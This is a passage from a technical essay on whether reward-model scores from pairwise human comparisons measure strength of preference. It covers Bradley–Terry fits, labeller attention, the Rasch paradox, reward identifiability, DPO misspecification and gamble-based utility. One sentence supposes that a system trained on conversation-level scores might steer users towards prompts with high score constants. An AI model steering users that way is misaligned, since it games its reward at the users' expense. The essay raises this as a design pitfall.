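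The psychologist Joel Michell made this objection in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004) to the models psychologists use to score tests, which also turn success rates into distances. He argued that all the information about distance in these models comes from the assumed distribution of errors. Psychologists, he wrote, "derive what they want most (measures) from what they know least". If the shape of the errors is unknown, the responses generally support only an ordering, unless they pass stricter tests of additive structure.

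### A typo and a medical error

Even with a correct link function, frequency wouldn't measure importance. Suppose a labeller compares two versions of a health answer that differ only in the spelling of "receive", and picks the correct spelling 99% of the time. In another pair, one version gives the right maximum dose of a painkiller and the other gives ten times as much. The labeller knows the right dose and again picks correctly 99% of the time. A logistic link assigns both pairs a gap of 4.6, yet the labeller would surely accept many typos to avoid the wrong dose.

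The win rate is high in both pairs because the worse version has no advantage over the better one. Economists call an option dominated when another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Ryan notes that people rarely choose a dominated option when the dominance is easy to see, and calls this a major limitation of models in which choice depends only on a difference in utility. A correction that changes nothing else always makes the uncorrected version a dominated option, however trivial the correction is.

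Comparisons with a different answer would reveal more. Let C be a health answer by another writer, about as good as the corrected versions. The version with the typo would still win almost half its comparisons with C, while the version with the wrong dose would lose nearly all of them. The typo version's win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, as in the earlier example, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match them. The fitted scores can only approximate these rates, and they depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

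### Pairs that are easy to compare

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that can handle the typo. The choice probability depends on the difference in utility divided by a distance:

P(a, b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a, b))

F is an increasing curve, such as the logistic, and d(a, b) measures how different the options are in kind. d obeys the usual rules for distances, so the direct route from a to b is never longer than a route through c. Even a tiny lead gives a high win rate between two versions of the same answer, because they are very close together, but the same lead barely affects the win rate between two answers by different writers, which are far apart.

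An old example told by the statistician Leonard Savage fits this model. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The store owner brings in a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, and the child still can't decide between it and the pony. But when asked to choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell.

He and Natenzon prove that choice probabilities over a finite set of options have this form if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity. This means that if a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, P(a, c) must be larger than the smaller of P(a, b) and P(b, c), unless all three are equal. With win rates of 60% and 80%, moderate transitivity requires P(a, c) to be above 60%, while strong transitivity requires more than 80% and weak transitivity requires only 50%. With five options, weak transitivity allows more than 17 times as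 many orderings of the pairs' win rates as moderate transitivity does.

The most direct evidence that ease of comparison matters comes from a task with a right answer. In 1969 Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape, even though the difference in area was the same. A logistic link would make the first difference 2.4 times the second.

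Choices between gambles show a similar pattern. He and Natenzon reanalyse an experiment with 21 Caltech undergraduates. The researchers adjusted a safe gamble and a risky one until each student was about equally likely to choose either, then added a third gamble that was plainly better than the safe one. Students chose the third gamble over the safe one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. Female túngara frogs choosing between recorded mating calls also violated strong transitivity while satisfying the moderate form.

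Pooled data may show the same pattern for a different reason. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58%, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61%. Chocolate and fruit may be hard to compare, but the same figures could come from people who never hesitate. Suppose 58% of people rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks third, 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last, 23% rank Fruit Snacks first and KitKat second, and 16% rank Fruit Snacks first and M&M's second. The 84% would then be the share of people who prefer KitKat to M&M's, and would not show how strongly any of them prefer it.

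Si tested the two explanations on the snack data and on judgements of which images looked alike. In both datasets, differences between people explained the violations of strong transitivity better than differences in difficulty did. Difficulty could still matter in other cases. Win rates of 90%, 90% and 60%, for instance, could come from one person who finds the last pair hard, but not from any mixture of people whose choices depend only on differences in utility.

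If difficulty does vary, strength becomes much harder to recover. He and Natenzon call the whole ratio of utility difference to distance the strength of preference, but only the numerator measures how much more a person values one option than another. Suppose a correct answer beats both a copy with a typo and a copy with the wrong dose 99% of the time, and the typo beats the wrong dose 98% of the time. Let F be the logistic curve, and suppose the typo lowers utility by 1 unit. If the wrong dose lowers it by 1.1 units, all three win rates can be reproduced with distances of 0.22 between the correct answer and the typo, 0.24 between the correct answer and the wrong dose, and 0.03 between the two flawed copies. If the wrong dose lowers utility by 12 units, distances of 0.22, 2.61 and 2.83 for the same pairs fit equally well. More labels on these pairs would never settle whether the wrong dose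 is slightly worse than the typo or 12 times as bad.

### What the labeller notices

In the health example, the labeller knew the right dose. Many wouldn't know it or wouldn't check. If labellers picked the correct dose only 55% of the time, the logistic gap would be 0.2, and a reward model would penalize the typo about 23 times as heavily as the medical error.

Xing's model of limited attention covers this case. In that model, labels determine only the product of attention and the difference in value. Xing proves that if attention can vary freely from pair to pair, any scores that agree with the majority choice on every pair can fit the choice probabilities perfectly, even when there is no default tendency towards one answer. The frequencies again determine only an order. If default tendencies can also vary freely, any scores at all will fit.

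A standard reward model may not recover even the order of the options. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but labellers find B's advantage over C much easier to see than A's advantage over B or C. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. The majority picks the more valuable option in every pair, but with equal numbers of labels on each pair, a Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A because B wins 64% of its comparisons overall and A wins 60%.

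Collecting more labels is an expensive remedy. The number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better is roughly proportional to 1/(attention × difference in value)², so a labeller who is a tenth as attentive has to supply about a hundred times as many. Even with that many labels, we can't separate the effect of attention from that of value.

Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The slope of the logistic curve, which shows how quickly accuracy rises with the gap, ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. At a gap of one unit, the first would choose correctly 61% of the time and the second 94%. Eyesight and effort may explain this as well as attention does, and judging angles isn't the same as judging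 answers. But if labellers differ as much as these participants did, a fitted gap depends heavily on who labelled the pair.

Evidence from votes on language models is less direct. Xing used 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to check whether the odds cancel around cycles, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The misfit is small, and uneven attention is only one possible cause. The votes pool many people and prompts, and a link function other than the logistic would also keep the odds from cancelling.

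### The Rasch paradox

If information about distance comes from errors, removing the errors should remove the information. Michell raised this as a paradox about the Rasch model, which psychologists use to score tests. In that model, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

where θ is the person's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person competing against a question. Psychologists often claim that abilities estimated in this way lie on an interval scale.

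In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), Michell imagines testing conditions improving until nothing but ability affects the answers. A person would then get a question right exactly when their ability was at least equal to its difficulty, and the results would only put people and questions in order. Better observation would turn an interval scale into an ordinal one, whereas in most sciences it improves measurement. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze, finds that they disappear when the haze clears, and so would suspect that the haze had produced them.

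The same thing would happen with labels. Suppose A leads B by 1 on the logistic scale and C leads D by 2, so A wins 73% of the time and C wins 88%. If labellers became ten times as consistent, the leads would grow to 10 and 20. A would then lose about once in 22,000 comparisons and C about once in 485 million. With a thousand labels on each pair, a developer would most likely see neither A nor C lose, and could not tell which lead was larger. With perfectly consistent labellers, no amount of data would help. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) likewise calls the utility that governs choice probabilities "immaterial" once all choices between distinct options are deterministic.

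Klaas Sijtsma denied in 2012 that there is a paradox, and Stephen Humphry replied that it can occur if measurement is precise enough. Sijtsma and Emons (2013) answered Humphry in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, arguing that the debate confuses formal models, ideas about how people respond to questions, and the data they produce. One way to develop this reply is to say that randomness is part of what the Rasch model means. On this view, removing the randomness gives a different model, so no single instrument gets worse as it becomes more precise. In *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, Michell (2014) still maintained that the paradox is genuine.

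Noise can help for ordinary reasons. A balance that shows only which pan is heavier cannot show that one pan holds 3 grams more than the other. But if we repeatedly add a random weight to one side or the other, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 grams, that pan will go down 84% of the time, and we can work out the 3 grams from that frequency. The calculation works because we know the distribution of the random weights in grams. Nobody has independently measured the noise in a labeller's judgement in units of value, so Michell's objection still applies to reward models, even if the paradox itself has an ordinary explanation.

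Suppose a company gives its labellers better instructions, which halves the noise in their choices. Every fitted gap between scores doubles, although nobody's values have changed. A developer who compared scores from before and after the change might conclude that people had come to care twice as much about everything.

Passing a test of fit to the Rasch model is weak evidence that the scores measure distances. *Measurement and Mind* reports a simulation that began with error-free answers from 1,000 imaginary people to ten questions, then mixed in random answers in steps of 5%. A standard test rejected the model when up to about 35% of the data was random, and found an apparently perfect fit from about 65% upwards. Random data can fit well because coin tosses satisfy the model exactly, with every ability equal to every difficulty. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the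 perspective of psychometrics* (2008) argues that fitting the model doesn't automatically produce measurement of the kind that representation theorems describe, though the model could in principle provide it. That depends on whether the attribute is a quantity, which requires separate tests.

### One label per pair

All of this assumes that choice probabilities are available. They aren't when each pair has only one label, and that label carries almost no information about strength of preference. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing calculated that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was.

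Pooling labels across similar pairs can partly make up for the missing repetitions. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between an answer that cites a source and one that doesn't, each on a different prompt and labelled only once. The answers are otherwise about equally good, and labellers pick the one with the source 730 times. A model that scores answers by their features will give the source a value of about 1, since a lead of 1 produces a 73% win rate. That value comes from the frequency across all the pairs, not from repeated judgements of any one pair. *ResponseRank* points out that standard RLHF has to rely entirely on such generalisation to learn strength.

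This works only if the pairs are alike. Suppose half the prompts are requests for jokes, where a source makes no difference, and half are medical questions, where it matters a great deal. Labellers pick the answer with the source 50% of the time for jokes and 96% for medicine. The overall figure is still 73%, so a model that doesn't distinguish the prompts will give the source a value of 1 everywhere. The true values on the logistic scale are 0 and 3.2. The model's estimate is lower than even their average, 1.6, because the logistic curve flattens out near 100%, where a much stronger preference raises the percentage only slightly.

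A language model has far richer features than this and would probably learn to separate jokes from medicine. It would be worse at separating pairs whose differences it can't detect or wasn't trained to distinguish. It would also learn both the average labeller's values and their inattention. If most people overlook a certain kind of medical error, pooling thousands of such comparisons gives a precise estimate of the gap, but one that is much too small.

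Accuracy on new comparisons is a poor check on learned strengths, because a model can predict the winner of every pair and still get the size of the gaps between options wrong. *ResponseRank* proposes a measure that ignores which option is better and computes the correlation, across many pairs, between the true and predicted sizes of the gap. A value of 1 means that the predicted gaps are proportional to the true ones, apart from a constant, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about the size of the gaps. The true gaps are known only in simulations, so checking a model on real answers requires some other evidence of strength, such as what people would pay for the better option or how long they take to choose it.

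## What a fitted reward score stands for when the data do not obey its model

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a score, even if the choices do not follow the model's formula. Cycles, uneven difficulty and uneven attention can all make choices depart from it. The scores still have a definite meaning, but that meaning depends on which pairs people compared as well as on what they chose.

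### When a score can reproduce the choices

Pukdee and colleagues call the choice probabilities that a dataset encodes its conditional preference distribution. Let P(x, a, b) be the share of all records in which the prompt is x, a won and b lost. The distribution consists of the probabilities

ω(a over b | x) = P(x, a, b) / (P(x, a, b) + P(x, b, a))

for every pair that appears in the data.

A Bradley–Terry score can reproduce these probabilities if and only if there is a positive number h(x, a) for each answer such that

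P(x, a, b) / P(x, b, a) = h(x, a) / h(x, b)

The left side is the odds that a beats b, and the score is the logarithm of h. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 90%, and a beats c 60%. The odds of a over b, b over c and c over a are 9, 9 and 2/3, which multiply to 54. Under the Bradley–Terry model they would multiply to 1, so no score fits. Xing proves that a score exists whenever the odds multiply to 1 around every cycle.

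Bradley–Terry scores always fit when winners and losers are drawn independently from two separate sources. Suppose the winning source supplies answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the losing source supplies them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. A then beats B with odds of (0.5 × 0.3) to (0.3 × 0.2), or 2.5 to 1. B beats C with the same odds, and A beats C with odds of 6.25 to 1, which is 2.5 squared, as the model requires. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the winning source to its frequency in the losing source, here 0.92, 0 and −0.92. Conversely, whenever Bradley–Terry scores fit, some process of this kind would give the same choice probabilities, though the actual data may have arisen differently.

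Pukdee and colleagues suggest using this as a diagnostic. For instance, if someone creates each winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data.

But passing the test doesn't show that a score measures value. A developer could take winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one without asking anybody to judge them. The Bradley–Terry model would fit exactly, and the score would measure how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given answer. Xing describes a similar problem with human labels. If labellers' default liking for familiar formats acts like a fixed bonus for each answer, the odds still cancel around every cycle, and the bonus becomes part of the score.

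### The nearest Bradley–Terry model

When no score fits, training finds the closest approximation. For a pair with true choice probability p and predicted probability q, the usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, the Bradley–Terry loss is the average of this quantity over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

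To find the best fit for a, b and c, we can use the slope of the loss. Raising a's score changes the loss at a rate equal to a's predicted wins minus its actual wins. At the best fit this rate is zero, so every answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. If each pair appears equally often, b wins as often as it loses, which puts its score halfway between the other two. Call the lead of a over b, and of b over c, d. Matching a's wins then requires

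σ(d) + σ(2d) = 0.9 + 0.6

which gives d ≈ 0.76. Other sampling rates give other scores.

| | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Fit, all pairs equally common | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| Fit, a–c ten times as common as each other pair | 57% | 57% | 63% |
| Fit, a–c never compared | 90% | 90% | 99% |

Each person's preferences are the same across the last three rows, yet the lead of a over b ranges from 0.27 to 2.2. The last row is the most misleading, because the model matches every pair in its data perfectly. Testing the model on new comparisons collected in the same way would reveal nothing wrong, since those wouldn't compare a with c either.

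More data makes the fit more precise but does not remove the error that arises when the data do not follow the model. Pukdee and colleagues took simulated choice probabilities that followed the Bradley–Terry model and altered them so that they no longer did, while keeping the nearest Bradley–Terry model the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the scores learned from each set approached the same target. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered data.

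"Nearest" also depends on the measure of distance. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its Bradley–Terry approximation by least squares on the log-odds. Applied to a, b and c with equal weights, this gives 70%, 70% and 85%, close to the standard fit. Xing shows that the two methods nearly agree when all choice probabilities are close to 50%. They can rank answers differently when probabilities are further from 50%. Suppose a beats c 99% of the time, while b beats c 90% of the time and a 55% of the time. With equal sampling, the standard fit puts b first, but least squares puts a first because the gap between 90% and 99% is much larger in log-odds than in probability.

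### A ranking by average win rate

The rule that predicted wins match actual wins also shows what the order of the scores means. Suppose every pair of answers appears equally often. Then for each answer a, the best fit satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a, b)

where both sums run over all the answers b, counting a's comparison with itself as half a win. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer. An answer therefore has a higher score exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

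This average is called the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule, and the connection to voting matters when the labels come from people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the result for data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the labeller was following. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014.

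The result holds only under equal sampling, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out. It also describes an ideal case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real reward models are trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons and are restricted to a limited family of functions, which obscures the rule they follow.

In practice, people often compare answers from a language model, which writes some answers much more often than others. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines the Borda count relative to the distribution from which an answer's opponents are drawn. If both answers in each comparison are drawn independently from that distribution, the derivation above still works with weighted sums, and the scores rank answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn answer from the model.

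A ranking of this kind can change during training. In Xing's earlier example, labellers choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. If the language model writes C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, A's average win rate is 59% and B's is 79%, so B gets the higher score. If training then shifts the model to writing B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, A's win rate is still 59%, but B's falls to 53%. A reward model fitted to new comparisons would now rank A first, although every labeller would choose as before.

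Average scores for groups of answers can mislead too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers in two groups. In pairs with one answer from each group, the log-odds favour the first group overall, but the best-fitting scores give that group the lower average.

### What remains undetermined when the model is true

Even if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and labels are unlimited, any constant can be added to all the scores for a prompt without changing the fit. Two medical answers that score 2 and 0 could equally score 7 and 5, and both might be dangerous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, notes that the loss doesn't directly measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

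These constants don't affect which policy is best on a given set of prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the medical prompt raises every policy's average score on that prompt by 5. The best policy also stays the same under the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. That policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The constant multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

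The constants do matter when a developer uses the scores for something else. A filter that blocks every answer scoring below 2.5 would block both medical answers on the first set of scores and neither on the second. Comparing two systems by their average score is safe only if both answered the same prompts. In a conversation, the system's answers influence what the user asks next, so a system trained to maximise its total score over the conversation might steer the user towards prompts that happen to have high constants.

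Groups of answers that no comparison links have the same problem even on one prompt, as when labellers never compare refusals with full answers. A weak link is nearly as bad as none, because it takes many labels to estimate the gap between the groups precisely. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity, which is low when two scoring functions could nearly agree on the pairs in the data but differ widely on the answers a developer wants to score. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of these, UltraFeedback. Two datasets that emphasise safety had connectivities of 3.3 and 0.9 (in units of 0.0001) and produced accuracies of 74% and 75%. SHP had a connectivity of 15.1 and an accuracy of 78%, despite smaller gaps between its scores. Training on UltraFeedback itself produced the highest accuracy,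 82%, with a connectivity of 9.0 and the largest gaps. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of subject matter, and the test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

Questions about single answers can supply the missing constants. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives each answer a normal distribution of values instead of one score. Comparisons alone can't determine the means and standard deviations, because shifting all the means by the same amount, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number, leaves every choice probability unchanged. Learning how often each answer's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds determines them. If an answer exceeds 0 in 84% of cases and 1 in 50%, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1.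 The method assumes that people apply the same thresholds to every prompt.

### Changes of reward that feedback cannot detect

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out a general version of this problem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), before most of the results above. They consider an agent that receives a reward at each of many steps. The value of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. For each kind of feedback, they ask which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged, even if the data were unlimited.

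| Feedback | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between any two pieces of runs | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Noisy choices between complete runs | Rewards for steps the agent can't reach; shaping |
| Error-free choices between any two pieces of runs | Rewards for steps that can't happen; multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and in some environments any change that keeps their order and leaves zero at zero |

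"Noisy" choices here are those that follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known amount of noise. They reveal more than error-free choices because the formula converts error rates into distances. Michell criticised this same dependence on assumed errors.

Shaping moves reward from one step to another without changing which runs are better. Suppose later rewards aren't discounted, and we add 5 whenever a robot enters the kitchen and subtract 5 whenever it leaves. A run that starts and ends outside the kitchen has the same total as before, however often the robot goes in. Shaping can also change every run's total by the same constant, which doesn't affect comparisons between runs either.

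The first row of the table has no free constant because its comparisons include empty pieces of runs, which have no steps and so a total reward of zero by definition. Comparing a single step with an empty piece shows how far that step's reward is from zero. Language-model labelling has no such reference point, since nobody compares an answer with an option whose value is fixed at zero. The free constant for each prompt therefore comes from the choice of comparisons, and a different design could remove it.

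Whether an undetectable change matters depends on what the developer wants to do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues say the ambiguity is tolerable for a given use if every reward function that fits the data would give the same result. Shaping is tolerable for finding the best policy because it doesn't change which policy is best. The ambiguity left by error-free choices can change the best policy when actions have uncertain outcomes, for the same reason that a ranking couldn't settle whether the risky system was better than the one that always gave the middle answer.

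An ambiguity in the reward function that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome G or outcome H with equal chance. Rewards of 1 for G and 1 for H have the same average as rewards of 2 for G and 0 for H, so watching an agent that cares only about averages can't distinguish them. If the action always leads to G in a new environment, it is worth 1 under the first reward function and 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from behaviour can be almost entirely unconstrained wherever the two environments differ. Comparisons of runs can distinguish the two reward functions, because people can compare a run that reached G with one that reached H. But these comparisons provide no evidence about steps that are possible only in the new environment.

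All these results assume that the learner has the right model of how the feedback was produced. A later Oxford thesis, *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, also considers the case where that model is wrong, and argues that no simple model can fully capture how people's behaviour relates to their preferences.

### What the features leave out

A reward model can recover only what its features can express. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the weights that affect differences between answers. If the two answers in every pair are in the same language, the data do not constrain the weight on language. The model will still score French and English answers differently if its features distinguish them, but those differences come from the fitting procedure.

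Even weights that do affect the differences can be impossible to recover. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies a person who makes no errors and values a weighted sum of known features. It proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn to predict this person's choices on pairs like those in the data, but can't recover the weights for many ways of drawing the pairs. Suppose, for example, that the features are accuracy and tone, both weights are positive, and the better answer in every pair is better on both. Any positive weights predict every choice correctly, so the data don't show how much accuracy the person would give up for a nicer tone.

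The learner can solve this by choosing the questions. It can offer one answer that is more accurate and another with a better tone, then adjust the trade-off according to the reply. With two features whose weights add up to 1, each reply can halve the range of possible weights, so ten replies narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Ge and colleagues show that this approach remains efficient with more features and with noisy replies.

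A limited model can also get the order wrong when the data are perfect. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, scoring each answer by the change in its log-probability. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the nearest set of scores that the language model can express, again weighted by how often each pair appears. In the paper's example, three answers have true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. But the language model has just one adjustable number, α, and can only express the scores α, −α and 0.

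If almost all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, the best fit matches the true gap between them by setting α to about 1. That puts the second answer last, although it is the best of the three. The fitted scores predict that it loses to the first answer 88% of the time, but it actually wins 73% of the time. Training on these comparisons makes the best answer rarer and lowers the average true score below its starting point. With equal numbers of comparisons on every pair, α would be about −0.43. The best answer would then come first, but the third would wrongly rank above the first. Real language models have billions of parameters, which makes errors this blatant less likely, but these models can't represent every possible set of scores either.

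Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor, into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and the other from preferences that no score can fit. They argue that richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing cycles in the preferences.

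In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A model whose features can't distinguish A from C has an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison, all of it from merging the two. If the features distinguish all three answers, the best-fitting scores are still equal because of the cycle, which now accounts for all of the same 0.057 excess loss.

The total is the same in both cases, and in general the best attainable total can't rise when features are added, because the new ones can be left unused. In experiments with ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, Dong and colleagues found that the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Since the best attainable total can't rise, the increase at higher numbers must come from how they fitted or constrained the scores.

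## Measuring strength of preference with gambles, payments and response times

The gaps between fitted reward scores depend on the shape of labellers' errors and on which pairs a developer collects. Other questions give more direct evidence of strength of preference. One method uses only forced choices, but between gambles, which lets it work even for a person who never makes errors.

### Gambles

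Suppose a person ranks three answers, a over b over c. We offer them a choice between b for certain and a gamble that gives a with probability p and c otherwise. When p is near 1 they will take the gamble, and when it is near 0 they will take b. If they are indifferent at p = 0.7, and we score a as 1 and c as 0, then b must score 0.7, the gamble's average score. Decision analysts call this a standard gamble. Each choice can halve the range that contains the indifference point, so seven choices narrow it to less than 0.01.

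For this person, a system that gives either the best or the worst answer is better than one that always gives the middle answer if it gives the best answer more than 70% of the time. We couldn't work out this threshold from an ordinal scale.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that such scores exist if preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now for gambles instead of single answers. The other two concern any gambles L, M and N:

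- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is better than M, then a chance p of L is better than the same chance of M, when the remaining chance leads to the same thing in both cases.

There is then a score u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. Only the zero and unit of u can be chosen freely, so u is an interval scale. This result doesn't require assuming a link function.

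Continuity guarantees that a number like 0.7 exists, and independence lets us reuse it in other gambles. For example, since b is as good as a 70% chance of a, we can substitute that chance for b in a gamble with even chances of b and c. The whole gamble is then as good as a 35% chance of a. Any gamble over the three answers reduces in this way to a single chance of a, and a larger chance is better.

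Even chances are enough, as Debreu (1958), in *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects*, showed. A coin toss between a and d is better than a coin toss between b and c exactly when

u(a) + u(d) > u(b) + u(c)

which rearranges to u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d). Each choice between two coin tosses therefore compares two gaps. An option as good as a coin toss between the best and the worst scores 0.5, an option as good as a coin toss between that one and the worst scores 0.25, and so on. As with the rods, this requires a rich supply of options.

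### Strength or attitude to risk

Whether the number 0.7 measures strength of preference is disputed. Suppose that for Ann, b is 70% of the way from c to a in strength of preference, and she judges gambles by their average strength. For Ben, b is only 49% of the way, but he dislikes risk and judges gambles by the average of the square root of strength. The square root of 0.49 is 0.7, so both are indifferent between b for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a and a 30% chance of c. If Ben's strengths are the squares of Ann's for every option, the two will agree on every choice between gambles, so those choices cannot reveal that their strengths differ.

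Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1954 that von Neumann and Morgenstern used the word "utility" in a peculiar sense. *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (Gerasimou, 2019) collects other warnings. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that these utilities reflect people's taste for gambling, and Paul Schoemaker later called them a "compound mixture" of strength of preference and attitude to risk. In 1982 James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed measuring strength of preference without gambles and treating the curve that connects it to u as the person's attitude to risk. Ann's curve is a straight line, and Ben's is the square root.

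The best defence of reading u as strength of preference starts from the fact that choices between bets already compare differences between payoffs. Suppose a person prefers one bet on a horse race to another, and that if the first horse wins, the preferred bet pays $50 and the other $20. Suppose those two payoffs then become $90 and $60, while the payoffs for every other horse stay the same. If the preference reverses, the step from $20 to $50 apparently counted for more than the step from $60 to $90. Wakker (1984), in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, proves that a person with a continuous, complete and transitive ranking of bets maximises expected utility exactly when such inferences never contradict each other, whichever horse they concern. The choices then contain a single consistent ordering of differences, which u represents. A defender of this reading can ask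 what a second kind of strength would add if no choice depended on it.

But Ben also satisfies Wakker's condition, so the condition can't show that the ordering in his bets is the one he would report if nobody mentioned gambling. Wakker claims only that it may help to relate the two notions. For a developer deciding how much risk of a bad answer to accept, u seems right because it includes the person's attitude to that risk. But u is not enough to report how much more the person values one answer than another.

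### When people violate independence

Maurice Allais devised the best-known test of independence in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If we set u($0) = 0, the first choice requires

0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million)

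and the second requires the opposite. No utilities fit both.

When people violate independence, an option's score depends on which gambles are used to measure it. Suppose someone is indifferent between b for certain and a 70% chance of a, with c otherwise. This puts b at 0.7 on a scale where c is 0 and a is 1. Independence implies that they are also indifferent between a 50% chance of b and a 35% chance of a, again with c otherwise. But people who are drawn to certainty will like b less once it is no longer certain. If this person is now indifferent at a 30% chance of a, the second measurement puts b at 0.6, and there is no better reason to accept one score than the other. Using coin tosses avoids certain options but doesn't solve the problem completely, because someone who gives extra weight to the worse result of every toss will make gaps between poor options look too large.

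One response is to treat the violations as mistakes and let people revise their choices, but then the scores describe the revised preferences and not the recorded ones. Another is to drop independence and accept a more complicated theory. Writers still disagree about whether expected utility is the standard of rational choice. Mongin and Baccelli describe regular waves of reappraisal, in which some conclude that it captures the essentials of rational agency, some dismiss it, and others accept it with qualifications.

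### Comparing one difference with another

We can leave risk out altogether by asking about differences. A parent might say that they prefer school A to school B by more than they prefer school C to school D. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet in 1955, and Veronika Köbberling in 2006, gave axioms under which such answers determine an interval scale. Write (a, b) for the step from b up to a. The person must be able to order all steps consistently, and two further conditions do much of the work:

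- Concatenation: if (a, b) is at least as large as (a′, b′), and (b, c) at least as large as (b′, c′), then (a, c) is at least as large as (a′, c′).
- Solvability: if (a, c) is larger than (d, e), and (d, e) is larger than (b, c), then some option f makes (f, c) exactly equal to (d, e).

If preferences satisfy solvability, their strength can be measured by counting equal steps. But Gerasimou notes that a finite set of options can satisfy solvability only if neighbouring options are equally spaced, and a handful of answers to a prompt rarely will be. Without solvability, the scores are only partly determined. If three answers are scored from 1 for a to 0 for c, learning that the step from b to a is larger than the step from c to b shows only that b scores below 0.5.

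The economist Paul Samuelson objected in 1938 that there was "absolutely no a priori reason" for a person's comparisons to satisfy concatenation. Gerasimou gives an example with four options, in which a person orders the steps from largest to smallest as

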